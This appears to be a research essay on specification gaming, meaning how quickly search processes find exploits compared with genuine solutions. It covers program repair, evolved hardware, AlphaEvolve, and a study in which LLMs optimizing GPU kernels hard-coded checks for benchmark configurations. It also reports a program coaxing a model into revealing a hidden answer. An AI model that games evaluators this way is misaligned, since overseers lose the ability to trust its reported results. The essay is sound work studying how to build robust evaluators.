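In a large but nearly uniform population, the third assumption fails. *N* then drops out of the formula, because extra copies of the same genotype don't help the population explore. Schaper and Louis replace it with a term that depends on the length of the genotype and on how often mutations leave the phenotype unchanged.

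Schaper and Louis tested the theory on RNA, a molecule whose sequence of letters determines the shape it folds into. The 1.1 trillion possible sequences of 20 letters fold into only 11,219 shapes. Starting from one common shape, simulated populations typically found the most frequent alternatives in about 1,000 generations. After two billion generations, they had still not found 42 percent of the shapes that a single mutation could have produced.

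In another simulation, two new shapes were fitter than the original, but mutation was about 45 times as likely to produce one as the other. The frequent shape was much more likely to take over, even when the rare one was much fitter. Schaper and Louis call this the "arrival of the frequent".

There are reasons to expect the same effect in evolved programs, though this is less certain. *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution*, a review of such models, reports an argument that similar results could hold wherever evolution works on discrete sequences, which would include program code. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* examines the digital branching figures that Richard Dawkins called biomorphs, and discusses evidence from several biological models that simple phenotypes tend to have the most genotypes. Many exploits are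 simple. For example, there are probably far more ways to edit a sorting program so that it returns an empty list than so that it sorts correctly.

The light-seeking robots of Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici may illustrate this. Each robot had two wheels and two light sensors, and evolution set the connections between them. In the textbook solution, each sensor drives the wheel on the opposite side, and the robot heads for the lamp with small corrections to the left and right. Many of the evolved robots instead spun towards the lamp in loops. Lehman and colleagues report that spinning fills an "extremely large" part of the search space, while the textbook solution needs a delicate balance and fills a tiny part.

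In the robots' original paper, Watson et al. (2002) are more cautious. Their controllers had four connection weights, each a whole number from −8 to 7, which makes 65,536 possible controllers. They suggest that one possible reason for the looping is that looping controllers take up a larger share of this space. But they also expected selection to favour looping, because looping robots could run their motors faster and seemed to reach the lamp more often. Frequency and score both favoured looping, so the case can't show which mattered more. Looping was also a legitimate solution, because the robots did reach the lamp. The space is small enough that someone could classify every controller in a simulator and measure the share that loop directly.

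### The race between exploit and solution

A search that could find an exploit may find the intended solution before it. Suppose that each evaluation has a constant chance *e* of producing an exploit and a constant chance *s* of producing the solution. Evaluations that produce neither don't affect the result, so the exploit comes first with probability:

*e* / (*e* + *s*)

If each evaluation has a 1 in 500 chance of finding an exploit (*e*) and a 1 in 20,000 chance of finding a solution (*s*), the exploit comes first about 98 percent of the time. The average wait for whichever comes first is 1/(*e* + *s*), or 488 evaluations. The wait is just as short in the 2 percent of runs that find the solution first, because a solution that appeared later would usually come after an exploit. A quick success is therefore weak evidence that the intended task was easy.

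How much coming first matters depends on when the search stops. GenProg stops at its first perfect score, so it returns whichever it finds first, an exploit or a genuine solution. A search that continues can replace a genuine solution with an exploit that scores higher, as happened in the long cache eviction run. *s* hardly matters in such a run, because an exploit whose score no genuine solution can match will end up in the lead if the run lasts long enough to find it.

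### When constant rates fail

The formula for the race is least reliable when the solution takes many steps and the exploit takes one. Suppose the solution needs ten rewarded steps, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance per evaluation, and the exploit has a 1 in 5,000 chance throughout. The average waits are 10,000 evaluations for the solution and 5,000 for the exploit. Treating both as constant rates gives the exploit a 67 percent chance of coming first. But the search has to complete all ten steps to reach the solution and could find the exploit during any of them, so the correct figure is 84 percent.

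The reverse can also happen, as in Q\*bert, where the search can't reach the exploit until it has made progress on the intended task. In such cases, the search would usually find an easy solution to the task before it found the exploit.

Rates also vary because a population spends some of its time where it can't reach the exploit. Martin, Schaper and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Poissonian Bursts in the Arrival of Phenotypic Variation*, call a genotype a "portal" if a single mutation can turn it into one with the new phenotype. In a nearly uniform population, the new phenotype appears repeatedly while the population is on a portal and not at all otherwise. The team simulated 1,000 RNA sequences and counted how often one new shape arose in each period of 3,000 generations. With a constant rate, about two-thirds of the counts would have been within one standard deviation of the average. In the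 simulation, only 0.18 percent were, with 73 percent below that range and 27 percent above it.

Such bursts make a higher score less of an advantage. In a model with constant rates, raising the fitness advantage of a new shape about a hundredfold cut the time until it took over by a factor of 62. With the full structure of RNA, the same change cut that time by a factor of only 2.6, because most of it was spent reaching a portal. If evolved programs behave similarly, an exploit with an enormous score may not take over much sooner than one with a modest advantage.

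Whether a population takes a simple path or crosses a fitness valley also depends on its size. Ochs and Desai (2015), in *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations*, modelled a population that could either gain one helpful mutation or go through a harmful one to reach a still fitter double mutant. Medium-sized populations were the most likely to take the simple path. In small populations, the harmful mutation sometimes spread by luck. In very large ones, so many individuals carried the harmful mutation that one of them often produced the double mutant before the simpler improvement took over. The exploit could be at the end of either path, so the model doesn't imply that any particular population size is safe.

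### What each practical factor changes

The practical choices in setting up a search affect different parts of these formulas:

| Factor | What it mainly changes | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator coverage | How many candidates count as exploits, and which steps earn credit | Lowers *e* when a new check closes a loophole, but can also change *s* |
| Search space and variation operator | The share of reachable candidates that are exploits or solutions, and the number of steps to each | Can raise or lower both *e* and *s* |
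| Diversity of the population | How many different sets of possible mutants the search samples | Makes *e* and *s* steadier and valleys easier to cross |
| Selection for novelty | Which halfway candidates survive | Can keep steps that the score would reject, towards exploits as well as solutions |

Two complications don't fit neatly into the table. Repeated testing on the same cases inflates scores by luck, even if no candidate is an exploit. Novelty search helps most when the scores are deceptive, that is, when they lead the search away from the goal.

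Changing *e* and *s* by the same factor changes the wait but not the odds that the exploit comes first. With rates of 1 in 500 and 1 in 20,000, adding useless building blocks that halve both would double the average wait to 976 evaluations, and the exploit would still come first 98 percent of the time. Starting from the same rates, a new test that removed nine-tenths of the exploits and left *s* alone would lengthen the average wait to 4,000 evaluations, but the exploit would still come first in 80 percent of runs. The designer would have to remove more than 97.5 percent of the exploits to make the solution more likely to come first.

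## Does a more thorough evaluator slow discovery?

A new check makes an honest result more likely if it removes a larger share of the exploits than of the solutions. Some checks remove far more exploits than others. The sorting program that returned an empty list would have passed on a thousand more test lists, but requiring the output to contain the same numbers as the input would have caught it on the first list. Counting the returned tokens would also have stopped the exploit in the cache eviction runs.

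A held-out check doesn't delay the search's discovery of an exploit, because the search doesn't receive the check's results. It helps people notice the exploit if the withheld tests differ from the others in a relevant way.

More tests of the same kind do delay the discovery of programs that pass by luck. If wrong programs each have a 50% chance of passing any given test, independently of the other tests, half of them pass one test but only one in 1,024 passes ten. Nine extra tests therefore make the average wait for such a program 512 times as long. The wait doesn't change for a program like the empty list, which passes every test for the same reason. Many real exploits probably fall between these two cases, and the delay then depends on how much the new tests resemble the old ones.

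### Wrong patches that pass the tests

Program repair allows a fairly direct comparison of weak and strong tests. In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015) ran GenProg and a similar tool on small C programs that students had written for an introductory course. Each assignment had two independent sets of tests, so the researchers could repair a program with one set and judge the patch with the other, held-out set. Repair tests with higher coverage produced better patches. But for programs that already passed most of their tests, the patches were as likely to break held-out tests as to fix them. The students' own fixes also overfitted, and the tools did no worse.

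In larger programs, the bigger problem was that some tests didn't check whether the output was correct. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, re-examined the patches that GenProg had reported for 55 of 105 bugs in open-source software. Some of the test scripts checked only a proxy, such as whether the program exited normally. When Qi and colleagues compared the outputs with the right answers, GenProg had a passing patch for only 18 of the 55 bugs and a correct one for only 2. Most of the patches amounted to deleting functionality.

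Checking the output therefore eliminated the apparent fixes for 37 bugs, but 16 of the remaining 18 were still wrong. Qi and colleagues then wrote tests that ruled out the wrong patches and ran the search again. It found no correct patches, and for most of the bugs it found no patch at all. The new tests greatly reduced *e*, but *s* was so close to zero that the search ran out of time. This is still an improvement, because an engineer is usually better off with no patch than with one that quietly deletes a feature. GenProg could presumably find a good repair for the web server, where one more test was enough.

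Both studies are about which candidates pass. Neither compares how many evaluations a wrong patch takes to appear under weak and strong tests.

### Resampling until something passes

The simplest search that uses a language model repeatedly asks it for a complete solution until one passes the tests. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied the limits of this method in *Inference Scaling fLaws*. The attempts are independent, so the formula for the race applies, with *e* as the chance that an attempt is wrong but passes and *s* as the chance that it is right. Allowing more attempts makes it more likely that one will pass, but doesn't change the odds that the first program to pass is wrong.

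Stroebl and colleagues used two collections of short programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP, whose original tests cover little. Programs that passed these tests were more often wrong when they came from weaker models. As a result, no amount of resampling could make a weak model as accurate as a sufficiently strong one is in a single attempt. If a wrong answer does more harm than no answer, the best number of attempts can be below ten.

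The number is so low partly because problems differ in difficulty. The search tends to find a correct program for an easy problem within a few attempts. The problems that remain after many attempts mostly have a small *s*, so a program that passes on one of them is more likely to be wrong than one that passes early on an easy problem, at least if the tests are equally weak for both.

### Sixteen kernels that failed to transfer

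Resampling does not use the scores of earlier attempts. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) studied a search that gives the language model those scores. Each task was to speed up a kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics processor. Twelve tasks came from cryptography. The other ten came from scientific computing and first appeared in *Metal-Sci* (Gallego, 2026).

Each run keeps one program, the incumbent. In every round, the model reads the incumbent, the latest attempt and their scores, and writes one new version. The evaluator runs this version in three configurations, such as three problem sizes, and gives it zero if any answer is wrong. Otherwise the score is an average of its speed across them, relative to what the hardware could achieve. The new version replaces the incumbent only if it scores higher. A fourth configuration is held out until the end.

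Gallego ran this loop 65 times in total, using Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. Most runs had 10 to 15 rounds, although the *Metal-Sci* paper lists 25 for one task. Each round scores one candidate, so a run had as many evaluations as rounds. No prompt encouraged the models to game the benchmark, and the task descriptions specified code that would work with any configuration.

In 53 of the runs, the final kernel was at least 5 percent faster than the original in the three measured configurations. Sixteen of these 53 wins failed to transfer, meaning that the kernel gained less than 5 percent in the held-out configuration or gave wrong answers there. An audit looked for the cause of each failure:

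| Cause | Wins | Example | Speed when measured | Speed when held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned for the measured configurations, slow in others | 9 | Sumcheck (Opus) | 8.14 times the original | 0.90 times |
| Wrong code that never ran during the search | 2 | Lookup argument (Gemini) | 36.5 times | Wrong answers |
| A strategy that suited the measured data | 3 | Bucket scatter (Gemini) | 6.87 times | 1.02 times |
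| Benign: the hardware was already at its limit | 2 | Wave equation (Opus) | 1.26 times | 1.00 times |

By this count, 14 of the 16 failures were gamed or overfitted. The auditor was a language model that had to cite specific code or measurements for each grade. A second model graded the same runs without seeing the first one's grades. The second model attributed the failures of two of the three kernels with an unsuitable strategy to noisy timing alone, which would reduce the 14 to 12.

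It is debatable how many of these kernels are exploits. They ran quickly and correctly in the configurations the evaluator scored, so in that respect they resemble Thompson's circuit more than the empty-list program. But many contain what Gallego calls a fingerprint, a test for the particular configuration in use. A kernel that detects the benchmark and speeds up only there takes advantage of a gap that the task description was meant to close.

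### When the fingerprints appeared

The exploit is easiest to date in the sumcheck kernel, which computes one step of a cryptographic proof. A setting called the degree was 2 in all the measured configurations and 3 in the held-out one. At iteration 4, Opus added a fast path for degree 2, and the new version became the incumbent. The description forbade building configuration values into the program as constants. The new kernel followed this rule because it read the degree at run time and then checked whether it was 2.

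The search took only four evaluations to find an exploit, but it was far from blind. Opus described degree 2 as "the benchmark case" in its response. A random mutation operator would have had to find both the check and the fast code behind it by chance.

Another kernel from the study is closer to what blind variation might produce, because selection on measured speed was enough to produce it. For a multiplication task, Opus rewrote a shared subroutine in a way that doubled the speed in the measured configurations. The held-out configuration used the same subroutine 15 times per thread instead of three, which exhausted the processor's fast local storage and cut the speed to about a third of the original. The kernel contained no test for the held-out configuration, and Opus never mentioned that configuration in its reasoning over ten rounds.

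At least one failure came late. In a fluid simulation, Opus reached 1.36 times the original speed by iteration 3 and made no further progress until iteration 23, when a new version reached 1.46 times. That version set a fixed size for the groups in which threads run. The audit later identified a cap on this size as the reason the kernel failed to transfer, so the overfitting probably began at iteration 23. A run with the usual limit of ten iterations would have ended before then.

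Gallego did not vary the number of measured configurations, so the study can't show directly how much extra configurations would delay a fingerprint. The failures do suggest that a few more would not help much. In most of the cryptographic tasks that produced fingerprints, the evaluator held the relevant setting constant. In the scientific tasks, it used three sizes, which were few enough to list, and the models wrote special code for them. A simulation of magnetic spins, for instance, checked for grids of width 256, 1,024 and 2,048, the three widths in the evaluator.

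### When the held-out check leaks

Three of the 12 cryptographic task descriptions accidentally revealed the held-out configuration. Four of the winning kernels on those tasks had separate code for that configuration and passed the held-out check. Because these four count as successes, Gallego's 30 percent failure rate understates how common fingerprints were.

To test whether the leak was responsible, Gallego reran the three tasks with all three models, once with the original description and once without the revealing details. Four of the nine kernels written from the original descriptions had special code for the held-out configuration. Without the details, none of those four model-and-task pairs produced such code.

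The share of kernels that passed the held-out check hardly changed, from seven of nine to eight of nine. In most cases the special code had been unnecessary, because a general kernel was just as fast. The exception was GPT-5.5 on a lattice cryptography task, where the held-out configuration used a different modulus, the number at which all the arithmetic wraps around. The kernel ran at 2.31 times the original speed when the description revealed that modulus, and at 0.68 times when it didn't. Opus and Gemini did better on the same task when the modulus wasn't revealed. Each combination was run only once, so some of these differences may be chance.

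Keeping a check secret also protects little if a language model can predict it. On a task involving chains of hashes, GPT-5.5 wrote special code for the held-out digest size even though the description no longer mentioned it, probably because the size belongs to a published standard. This did no harm, since the kernel was fast at every size. Gallego recommends choosing values that no one would think to list, and points out that the grid sizes 192 and 1,536 caught two fingerprints because neither size is a power of two.

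### How far feedback can inflate a score

Gallego also proves a limit on how misleading a score can become. Suppose that the evaluator uses *N* test instances drawn at random from all the cases that matter, and that scores lie in a range of width *B*. Over the whole run, the search receives *k* bits of feedback. Then, with probability 1 − β, no candidate's measured score exceeds its true average by more than:

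*r* = *B* × √( ((*k* + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / 2*N* )

The proof works by counting the candidates the search could propose. Suppose each round returns one bit, which records whether the new candidate beat the incumbent. Ten rounds can produce at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different sequences of answers. If the search's random choices are fixed in advance, the answers determine every candidate it proposes. All the candidates it could propose therefore fit on a list of at most 2,048, and the list is fixed before anyone draws the tests. For each candidate on the list, the chance of a score far above the true average falls exponentially as *N* grows. Adding up these chances over the list gives the limit.

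More feedback gives the search more chances at a lucky score, and more tests make each lucky score rarer. When the amount of feedback, *k*, is large, the possible inflation grows roughly as the square root of *k*/*N*, where *N* is the number of tests. Quadrupling the number of tests therefore halves the possible inflation, and quadrupling the feedback doubles it.

Gallego works through an example with ten rounds of one-bit feedback, three configurations and 95 percent confidence. The formula gives a margin of *r* = 1.33*B*, where *B* is the whole range of scores, so the measured score guarantees nothing about the true score. Reducing the margin to a tenth of the range would take about 530 configurations. The real evaluator returned three speeds in every round, which Gallego counts as 64 bits each, or 1,920 bits over ten rounds. With that much feedback, that smaller margin would take about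 67,000 configurations.

A second theorem shows that a search can achieve inflation of this order, so the formula is not far too pessimistic. Suppose the test instances fall into 12 equally common types, and a program can be written to recognise each type and do better or worse on it. The search pairs up the types. For each pair, it submits a program that does well on one type and badly on the other, and checks whether it beats a neutral program. The result shows which type is more common in the test set. After six comparisons, the search builds a program that does well on the more common type in every pair and badly on the other. Its true average is no better than the neutral program's, because its gains and losses cancel out over all cases. On a set of 48 tests, however, its expected score is at least 3 points too high on a scale of 100, and about 14 points too high in Gallego's simulation.

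The theorem bounds inflation, but it can't be used to predict when search will find a given exploit. The possible inflation grows with the number of rounds, but a particular fingerprint may appear in round 4, in round 23 or never. The theorem's assumptions also fit the kernel benchmark poorly, since the benchmark used three hand-picked configurations instead of a random sample.

It also doesn't cover missing requirements, because "true average" means the average of the same score over all possible cases. The empty-list program gets a perfect score on the tests and would get one on every other list, so by this definition its score isn't inflated. Collecting 67,000 test lists would give a designer strong statistical grounds for trusting the score, even though it measures the wrong thing.

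### Loose tolerances and degenerate solutions

Many of the loopholes in AlphaEvolve's mathematical runs came from this kind of slight error in the score. Tao (2025), a mathematician on the project, describes several in the blog post *math discovery at scale*. One problem asked for a convex polygon in which every corner is exactly the same distance from four other corners. The first verifier treated distances as equal if they differed by less than a very small tolerance. AlphaEvolve "promptly" placed many of the corners in almost the same spot, so that the differences fell within the tolerance.

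In the version that Georgiev and colleagues describe, the score divides the error by the square of the polygon's shortest side, so crowding the corners together now makes the score worse. AlphaEvolve then found polygons in which every corner has three others at the same distance. It found none with four, and nobody knows whether one exists.

Another run had to find the smallest possible share of triangles in a network for every possible density of connections. AlphaEvolve proposed 100 networks, each giving one point on a graph, and the evaluator joined the points with straight lines and measured the area below them. The true curve bulges upwards in places, so a straight line between two valid points can pass through values that no network can reach. AlphaEvolve spaced its points to exploit this and got a smaller area than the proven optimum, which revealed the exploit. The team replaced the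 straight lines with provable bounds, and the search then converged on the correct curve.

The first problem the team tried had a similar loophole, and they never went back to close it. AlphaEvolve could suggest any function, and the evaluator estimated its integral numerically. According to Georgiev and colleagues, AlphaEvolve "always eventually" found a highly irregular function that the numerical method integrated incorrectly, producing an impossibly high score. They say they would now allow only step functions with a fixed step size, a restriction that had worked well on related problems. That fix would limit what the search can propose and leave the evaluator mostly unchanged.

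An evaluator can also leak the answer. In a guessing game, AlphaEvolve wrote programs that had to identify a hidden function, partly by questioning a cheap language model that had access to it but was instructed not to reveal it. After a while, the programs' questions sometimes led the model to repeat the formula in its reply, and the best programs simply triggered this as quickly as possible. Georgiev and colleagues then restricted the model to answering "yes" or "no". That seemed to work better, though the model often gave wrong answers.

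For some problems, the team built protection into the score:

- In a search for infinite cylinders that all touch each other, the evaluator required every contact to lie within a large cube. Otherwise, nearly parallel cylinders could have exploited rounding errors by meeting extremely far away.
- In a search for sets of points that avoid certain polygons, any set with two points too close together, or three almost in a line, got the worst possible score.
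- In the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest shape that fits round a corner, the evaluator counted only the parts of the sofa that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout the move. Checking separate moments would have allowed the sofa to cut through a wall in between.

With the conservative score, AlphaEvolve came within 0.02 percent of the area of the best possible sofa.

The sofa and triangle scores both rely on proven bounds, so any error counts against the candidate. Such a score may undervalue a good solution, but it can't reward an impossible one, however long the search runs. Sampling more points or using a smaller tolerance narrows the gaps in an evaluator, but a search that is good at finding narrow gaps may still exploit them. Tao recommends exact arithmetic and worst-case bounds for this reason, and says designing such verifiers takes a "non-trivial amount of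 human effort".

A more thorough evaluator can also take more computing time. On a problem about how tightly a function and its frequency spectrum can both be concentrated, the team compared a fast verifier that used ordinary decimal arithmetic and sometimes let exploits through with a slower, more reliable one that used exact fractions. With a slower verifier, the search takes more hours to find an exploit, even if it needs the same number of evaluations, and more hours to reach the genuine solution.

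The two accounts are as vague about timing as the older anecdotes, giving only "promptly", "after a while" and "always eventually".

### After the first fix

Fixing one loophole sometimes leads straight to another. Three anecdotes in the collection by Lehman and colleagues follow a search past its first repair.

After the motionless towers, Krcah changed the score for the jumping creatures from the height of their centre of gravity to the height reached by the block that started closest to the ground. Some of the new creatures scored nearly ten times as high as before, but they weren't jumping either. Each had a heavy head on top of a long pole. It kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot high into the air.

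William Punch and collaborators used evolution to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, with a physicist's energy model as the evaluator. The search placed all the atoms at the same point, which the model scored as excellent. The physicist changed the model to rule this out. The next search found another very low-energy arrangement that broke a different law of physics, and the physicist gave up on the collaboration.

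Ofria needed two fixes to stop digital organisms from cheating a test for fast copiers. The organisms were recognising the test's inputs, so Ofria replaced the fixed inputs with random ones like those in their normal environment. The organisms then evolved to use the random inputs to decide by chance whether to perform the tasks that sped up their copying. One that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test, after which it could copy faster in the main population. Ofria then stopped relying on the separate test and solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and removing any organism that was about to copy faster than its ancestors.

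Without dates, these accounts can't show whether the second exploit took longer. The race model suggests when it should. Suppose that exploit A has a 1 in 100 chance of appearing in each evaluation, exploit B has 1 in 1,000 and the solution has 1 in 10,000:

| Exploits still open | Average wait for an exploit or the solution | Chance that an exploit comes first |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 90 evaluations | 99% |
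| B only | 909 evaluations | 91% |
| Neither | 10,000 evaluations | 0% |

The most frequent exploit usually appears first, so a designer who fixes exploits in the order they appear tends to remove the ones that search finds fastest. Each fix in this example makes the wait about ten times as long, but after the first fix, the search still finds an exploit before the solution in nine runs out of ten. A designer who sees only that the next run also ended in an exploit might conclude that the fix had no effect.

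In the model, a fix removes one exploit and changes nothing else. The carbon patch may have come close, since it ruled out one impossible arrangement and kept the rest of the energy model. If so, the second arrangement had probably been available from the start. Krcah instead replaced the whole score. Raising the foot by toppling had earned nothing under the old score, so the change closed one loophole and opened another, and there is no reason to expect the second to take longer to find. Ofria's random inputs reduced the reward for cheating, because cheats that had always passed the test now sometimes failed it. That should slow their spread more than it delays their first appearance.

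A fix is also less likely to delay the search if the search resumes from the old population. Candidates that exploited the first loophole may need only a small change to exploit the second. This was probably true of organisms in Ofria's experiment that already responded to their inputs. Restarting from scratch removes that advantage, but it also discards any progress toward the intended goal.

Other cases suggest that fixes can make exploits take much longer to find. In the reruns by Qi and colleagues, most searches ended without finding anything that passed the stronger tests. The triangle problem needed only one repair. In both cases, the new check rejected a whole class of wrong answers, whatever form they took.

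A narrower fix, such as a rule against checking for degree 2, may achieve much less. Gallego repeated the sumcheck task with the same model and evaluator, and the final kernel was again slower than the original in the held-out configuration, at 0.89 times its speed. This second kernel had no special path for degree 2, so the rule would have blocked only the first. The model had instead sped up the arithmetic for the number system used in the three measured configurations and left the arithmetic for the held-out one unchanged.

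## Does a freer search space bring exploits sooner?

A designer can change what the search can produce instead of changing the evaluator. A freer space usually contains more exploits, but it is also larger, so each evaluation may be less likely to find one. Whether exploits come sooner depends on how the change affects the shares of exploits and solutions among the candidates the search can reach.

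A freer search space can delay the first exploit and still make an exploit more likely to turn up before a solution. For example, suppose a space holds a million candidates, of which 1,000 are exploits and 50 are solutions. A search that draws at random needs 1,000 evaluations on average to find an exploit, and it finds one before a solution about 95 percent of the time. The designer then adds nine million candidates, so that the space holds 5,000 exploits and 100 solutions. The search now needs 2,000 evaluations on average to find an exploit, but it finds one before a solution about 98 percent of the time.

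### Counting the patches that pass

The best direct measurement comes from program repair. Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, studied two repair tools, SPR and Prophet, on 69 bugs in eight open-source programs. Both tools generate a list of candidate patches and test them in order. SPR orders the list by hand-written rules, and Prophet by a statistical model trained on programmers' past fixes.

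Long and Rinard varied the search space in three ways. They let the tools edit the 100, 200, 300 or 2,000 statements most likely to contain the bug, with 200 as the standard setting. They allowed richer conditions, so that a patch could check whether one variable was larger than another, as well as whether a variable equalled a constant. They also allowed richer replacement values, such as the sum of two variables. Combining these options gave 16 versions of the space for each bug.

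Correct patches were rare in every version. For 45 of the 69 bugs there were none, and no bug had more than four. Wrong patches that passed all the tests were far more common. In most programs, the tools typically found hundreds of passing patches per bug, and sometimes a thousand. For the PHP interpreter they typically found tens, probably because PHP came with 8,471 tests and no other program had more than 773.

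The largest space held correct patches for 24 bugs, against 19 for the standard one. Even so, Prophet came up with fewer correct patches. The table covers those 24 bugs, with 12 hours of search for each, and adds together the results for PHP and the other programs:

| Prophet's search space | Bugs with a correct patch in the space | Correct patch passed first | Wrong patch passed first | Nothing passed | Passing patches found | Correct patches among them |
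|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (200 statements) | 19 | 15 | 7 | 2 | 2,849 | 25 |
| Richer conditions | 19 | 11 | 11 | 2 | 11,415 | 19 |
| 2,000 statements | 20 | 11 | 7 | 6 | 1,346 | 17 |
| All three extensions | 24 | 6 | 11 | 7 | 8,102 | 11 |

Richer conditions and extra statements each left Prophet with four fewer correct results, but in different ways. Richer conditions made passing patches more common among the candidates Prophet tested. It found four times as many of them, and wrong ones came first for 11 bugs instead of seven. Extra statements to edit seem to have made passing patches rarer among the candidates tested. Prophet found fewer than half as many as it did without the extra statements. Wrong patches came first no more often, but the search ran out of time more often.

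A bug in libtiff, a library for image files, is an extreme example of the first effect. Prophet works from templates, which are patches with details such as the condition left blank. With 100 statements and simple conditions, it tried all 34,863 templates and found 328 passing patches, one of them correct. With richer conditions, it had time to try only 4,576 templates but found 3,889 passing patches, again with one correct.

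The order in which a tool tries its candidates matters as well as density. Richer conditions also gave SPR about four times as many passing patches, yet the first patch to pass was still correct for 11 bugs and wrong for 10. Neither SPR nor Prophet is blind, and a blind search would probably do worse. Outside PHP, checking the first ten passing patches for each bug in the standard space would have found a correct one for five bugs in Prophet's order, but for only about two in a random order.

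A small search space can also leave out the correct patches. Long and Rinard point out that most of the correct patches in their standard space lie outside the space that GenProg searches. If a space contains no correct patch for a bug, any patch that passes the tests is wrong, however few candidates there are.

### A circuit with no clock

*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes a search with much more freedom than a circuit designer would normally want. The search used a corner of 10 by 10 cells on a field-programmable gate array, a chip with a grid of simple logic cells whose functions and connections can be changed by software. A string of 1,800 bits set the configuration of the corner. The circuit had to give a steady high voltage for one of two tones, at 1 and 10 kilohertz, and a steady low voltage for the other.

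A digital designer would normally time the input against a clock, a regular signal that keeps the parts of a circuit in step. Thompson supplied no clock and no components outside the chip. The circuit did not need separate modules and could use any feedback loops. Each cell responds in a few nanoseconds, roughly 100,000 times faster than the tones repeat. Many people thought the task was impossible under these conditions.

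The search began with 50 random strings. Each circuit ran on the real chip for five seconds, and its score was essentially the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones. The best circuit passed unchanged into the next generation. The other 49 came from crossover and mutation, with an average of 2.7 mutations each. The run took two to three weeks and lasted 5,000 generations, or about 250,000 evaluations.

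Thompson kept an oscilloscope on the output, so the stages have dates:

| Generation | Approximate evaluations | Best circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 220 | 11,000 | Mostly copied the input, with a ripple too fast for the chip's logic to produce by normal switching |
| 650 | 32,500 | Mostly high for the low tone, but still copied the high one |
| 1,400 | 70,000 | Mostly high for one tone and mostly low for the other |
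| 3,500 | 175,000 | Looked perfect, apart from rare spikes |
| 4,100 | 205,000 | No more spikes |

The ripple at generation 220 shows that, long before the circuits could do the task, they were behaving in ways that digital design rules out. The final circuit needed only 32 cells. Some of these had no wired path to the output, yet holding them at a constant value made the circuit perform worse. Thompson suggests that they affected their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling.

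The circuit depended less on its surroundings than the usual retelling suggests. It worked perfectly across the 10-degree Celsius range that the population had experienced, and made small errors outside it. Thompson also moved the final population to a different part of the same chip. The best circuit lost about 7 percent of its score, but another member came within 0.1 percent of perfect, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. Thompson expected problems on a different chip too, and planned to test each candidate on about ten chips at once.

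The experiment also had a simpler exploit. A circuit that just connected the input to the output should have scored zero, but slight errors in measuring the voltages gave it some credit. The search could not progress beyond these circuits until Thompson recalibrated the score. Such a connection is probably much easier to find than a circuit that distinguishes tones.

Thompson didn't run the same search under ordinary design rules, so the experiment can't show whether the freer search space made the search faster. Under his scoring, either tone could produce the high output, because "the more solutions there are, the easier they are to find." Exploits should also be easier to find when there are more of them, provided that the search space doesn't grow faster than their number.

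In a later experiment, *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) restricted the search space. They used a modern chip on which 96 blocks of logic had 864 configuration bits each, nearly 83,000 in all. They judged this far too many to search, so they let each block perform one logic function on signals from at most two neighbours. One task was to produce pulses at a chosen frequency, and the evaluator counted the pulses in one second. The best circuit reached the maximum score at around generation 75, but its pulses were unevenly spaced and its measured frequency strayed from the target by up to 100 hertz. Whether or not this counts as an exploit, restricting the wiring did not prevent a circuit with irregular pulses from getting the maximum score.

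### Bodies that fall over

In 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks. The search could change both a creature's body and the network that controlled its joints. To get creatures that could walk or crawl, Sims scored them by their average speed over the ground in ten simulated seconds. According to Lehman and colleagues, the creatures evolved to be tall and rigid and fell over, and some added a somersault to keep moving. Sims then let each creature settle under gravity before the scoring began.

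The search could find this exploit because it was free to change the body. A low, fixed body would have had no height to fall from, whatever its controller did. Selection could probably also build up the exploit gradually, as with Krcah's towers.

Letting the search vary body size can also allow exploits. Nick Cheney and collaborators evolved soft robots in a simulator that saved computing time by taking longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. Some robots shrank to a few cells. During the long steps, their lowest cells sank into the floor and the simulator pushed those cells back out, which made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the ground. The researchers fixed this partly by setting a minimum body size.

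An entry in a 1997 student competition found an exploit that depended on how it encoded moves. The game was five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board, and the encoding let an evolved network choose squares very far away. Opponents' programs enlarged their boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory, crashed and lost the match. An encoding that allowed only squares near existing pieces would have prevented this.

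These anecdotes are good evidence that freedom can make an exploit possible, but none includes a run with a restricted body or encoding for comparison.

### Pixels and patterns

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) is a rare study that changed how a search represents its candidates and also reported the number of generations. It evolved images and scored them by how confidently a neural network assigned them to a class. One of the two networks tested recognised handwritten digits, and the other was a version of AlexNet, an influential 2012 network, trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. Both are far behind current systems, but the comparison of representations is still useful. The search used MAP-Elites, an algorithm that kept the best image found for each class.

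The team tried two encodings. The first stored and mutated every pixel independently, which took 784 numbers for a digit image and 196,608 for an ImageNet image. The second stored a small network that computed each pixel's colour from its position, so changing one part of the network can add stripes or symmetry to the whole picture.

| Classifier | Encoding | Generations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
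| Digits | Pixels | Fewer than 50 | Images at 99.99% confidence for every digit, in every run |
| Digits | Patterns | "A few" | Images at 99.99% confidence |
| ImageNet | Pixels | 20,000 | Median confidence of 21.59%, with at least 99% for 45 classes |
| ImageNet | Patterns | 5,000 | Median confidence of 88.11% |

In most of these images, people could not recognise the object that the classifier identified. The researchers had hoped for recognisable pictures, and the pattern encoding can produce them, since visitors to the website Picbreeder had evolved some by picking the images they liked. Nguyen and colleagues' leading explanation is that a classifier of this kind divides all possible images among its classes, so the region it assigns to starfish may be far larger than the region real pictures of starfish occupy.

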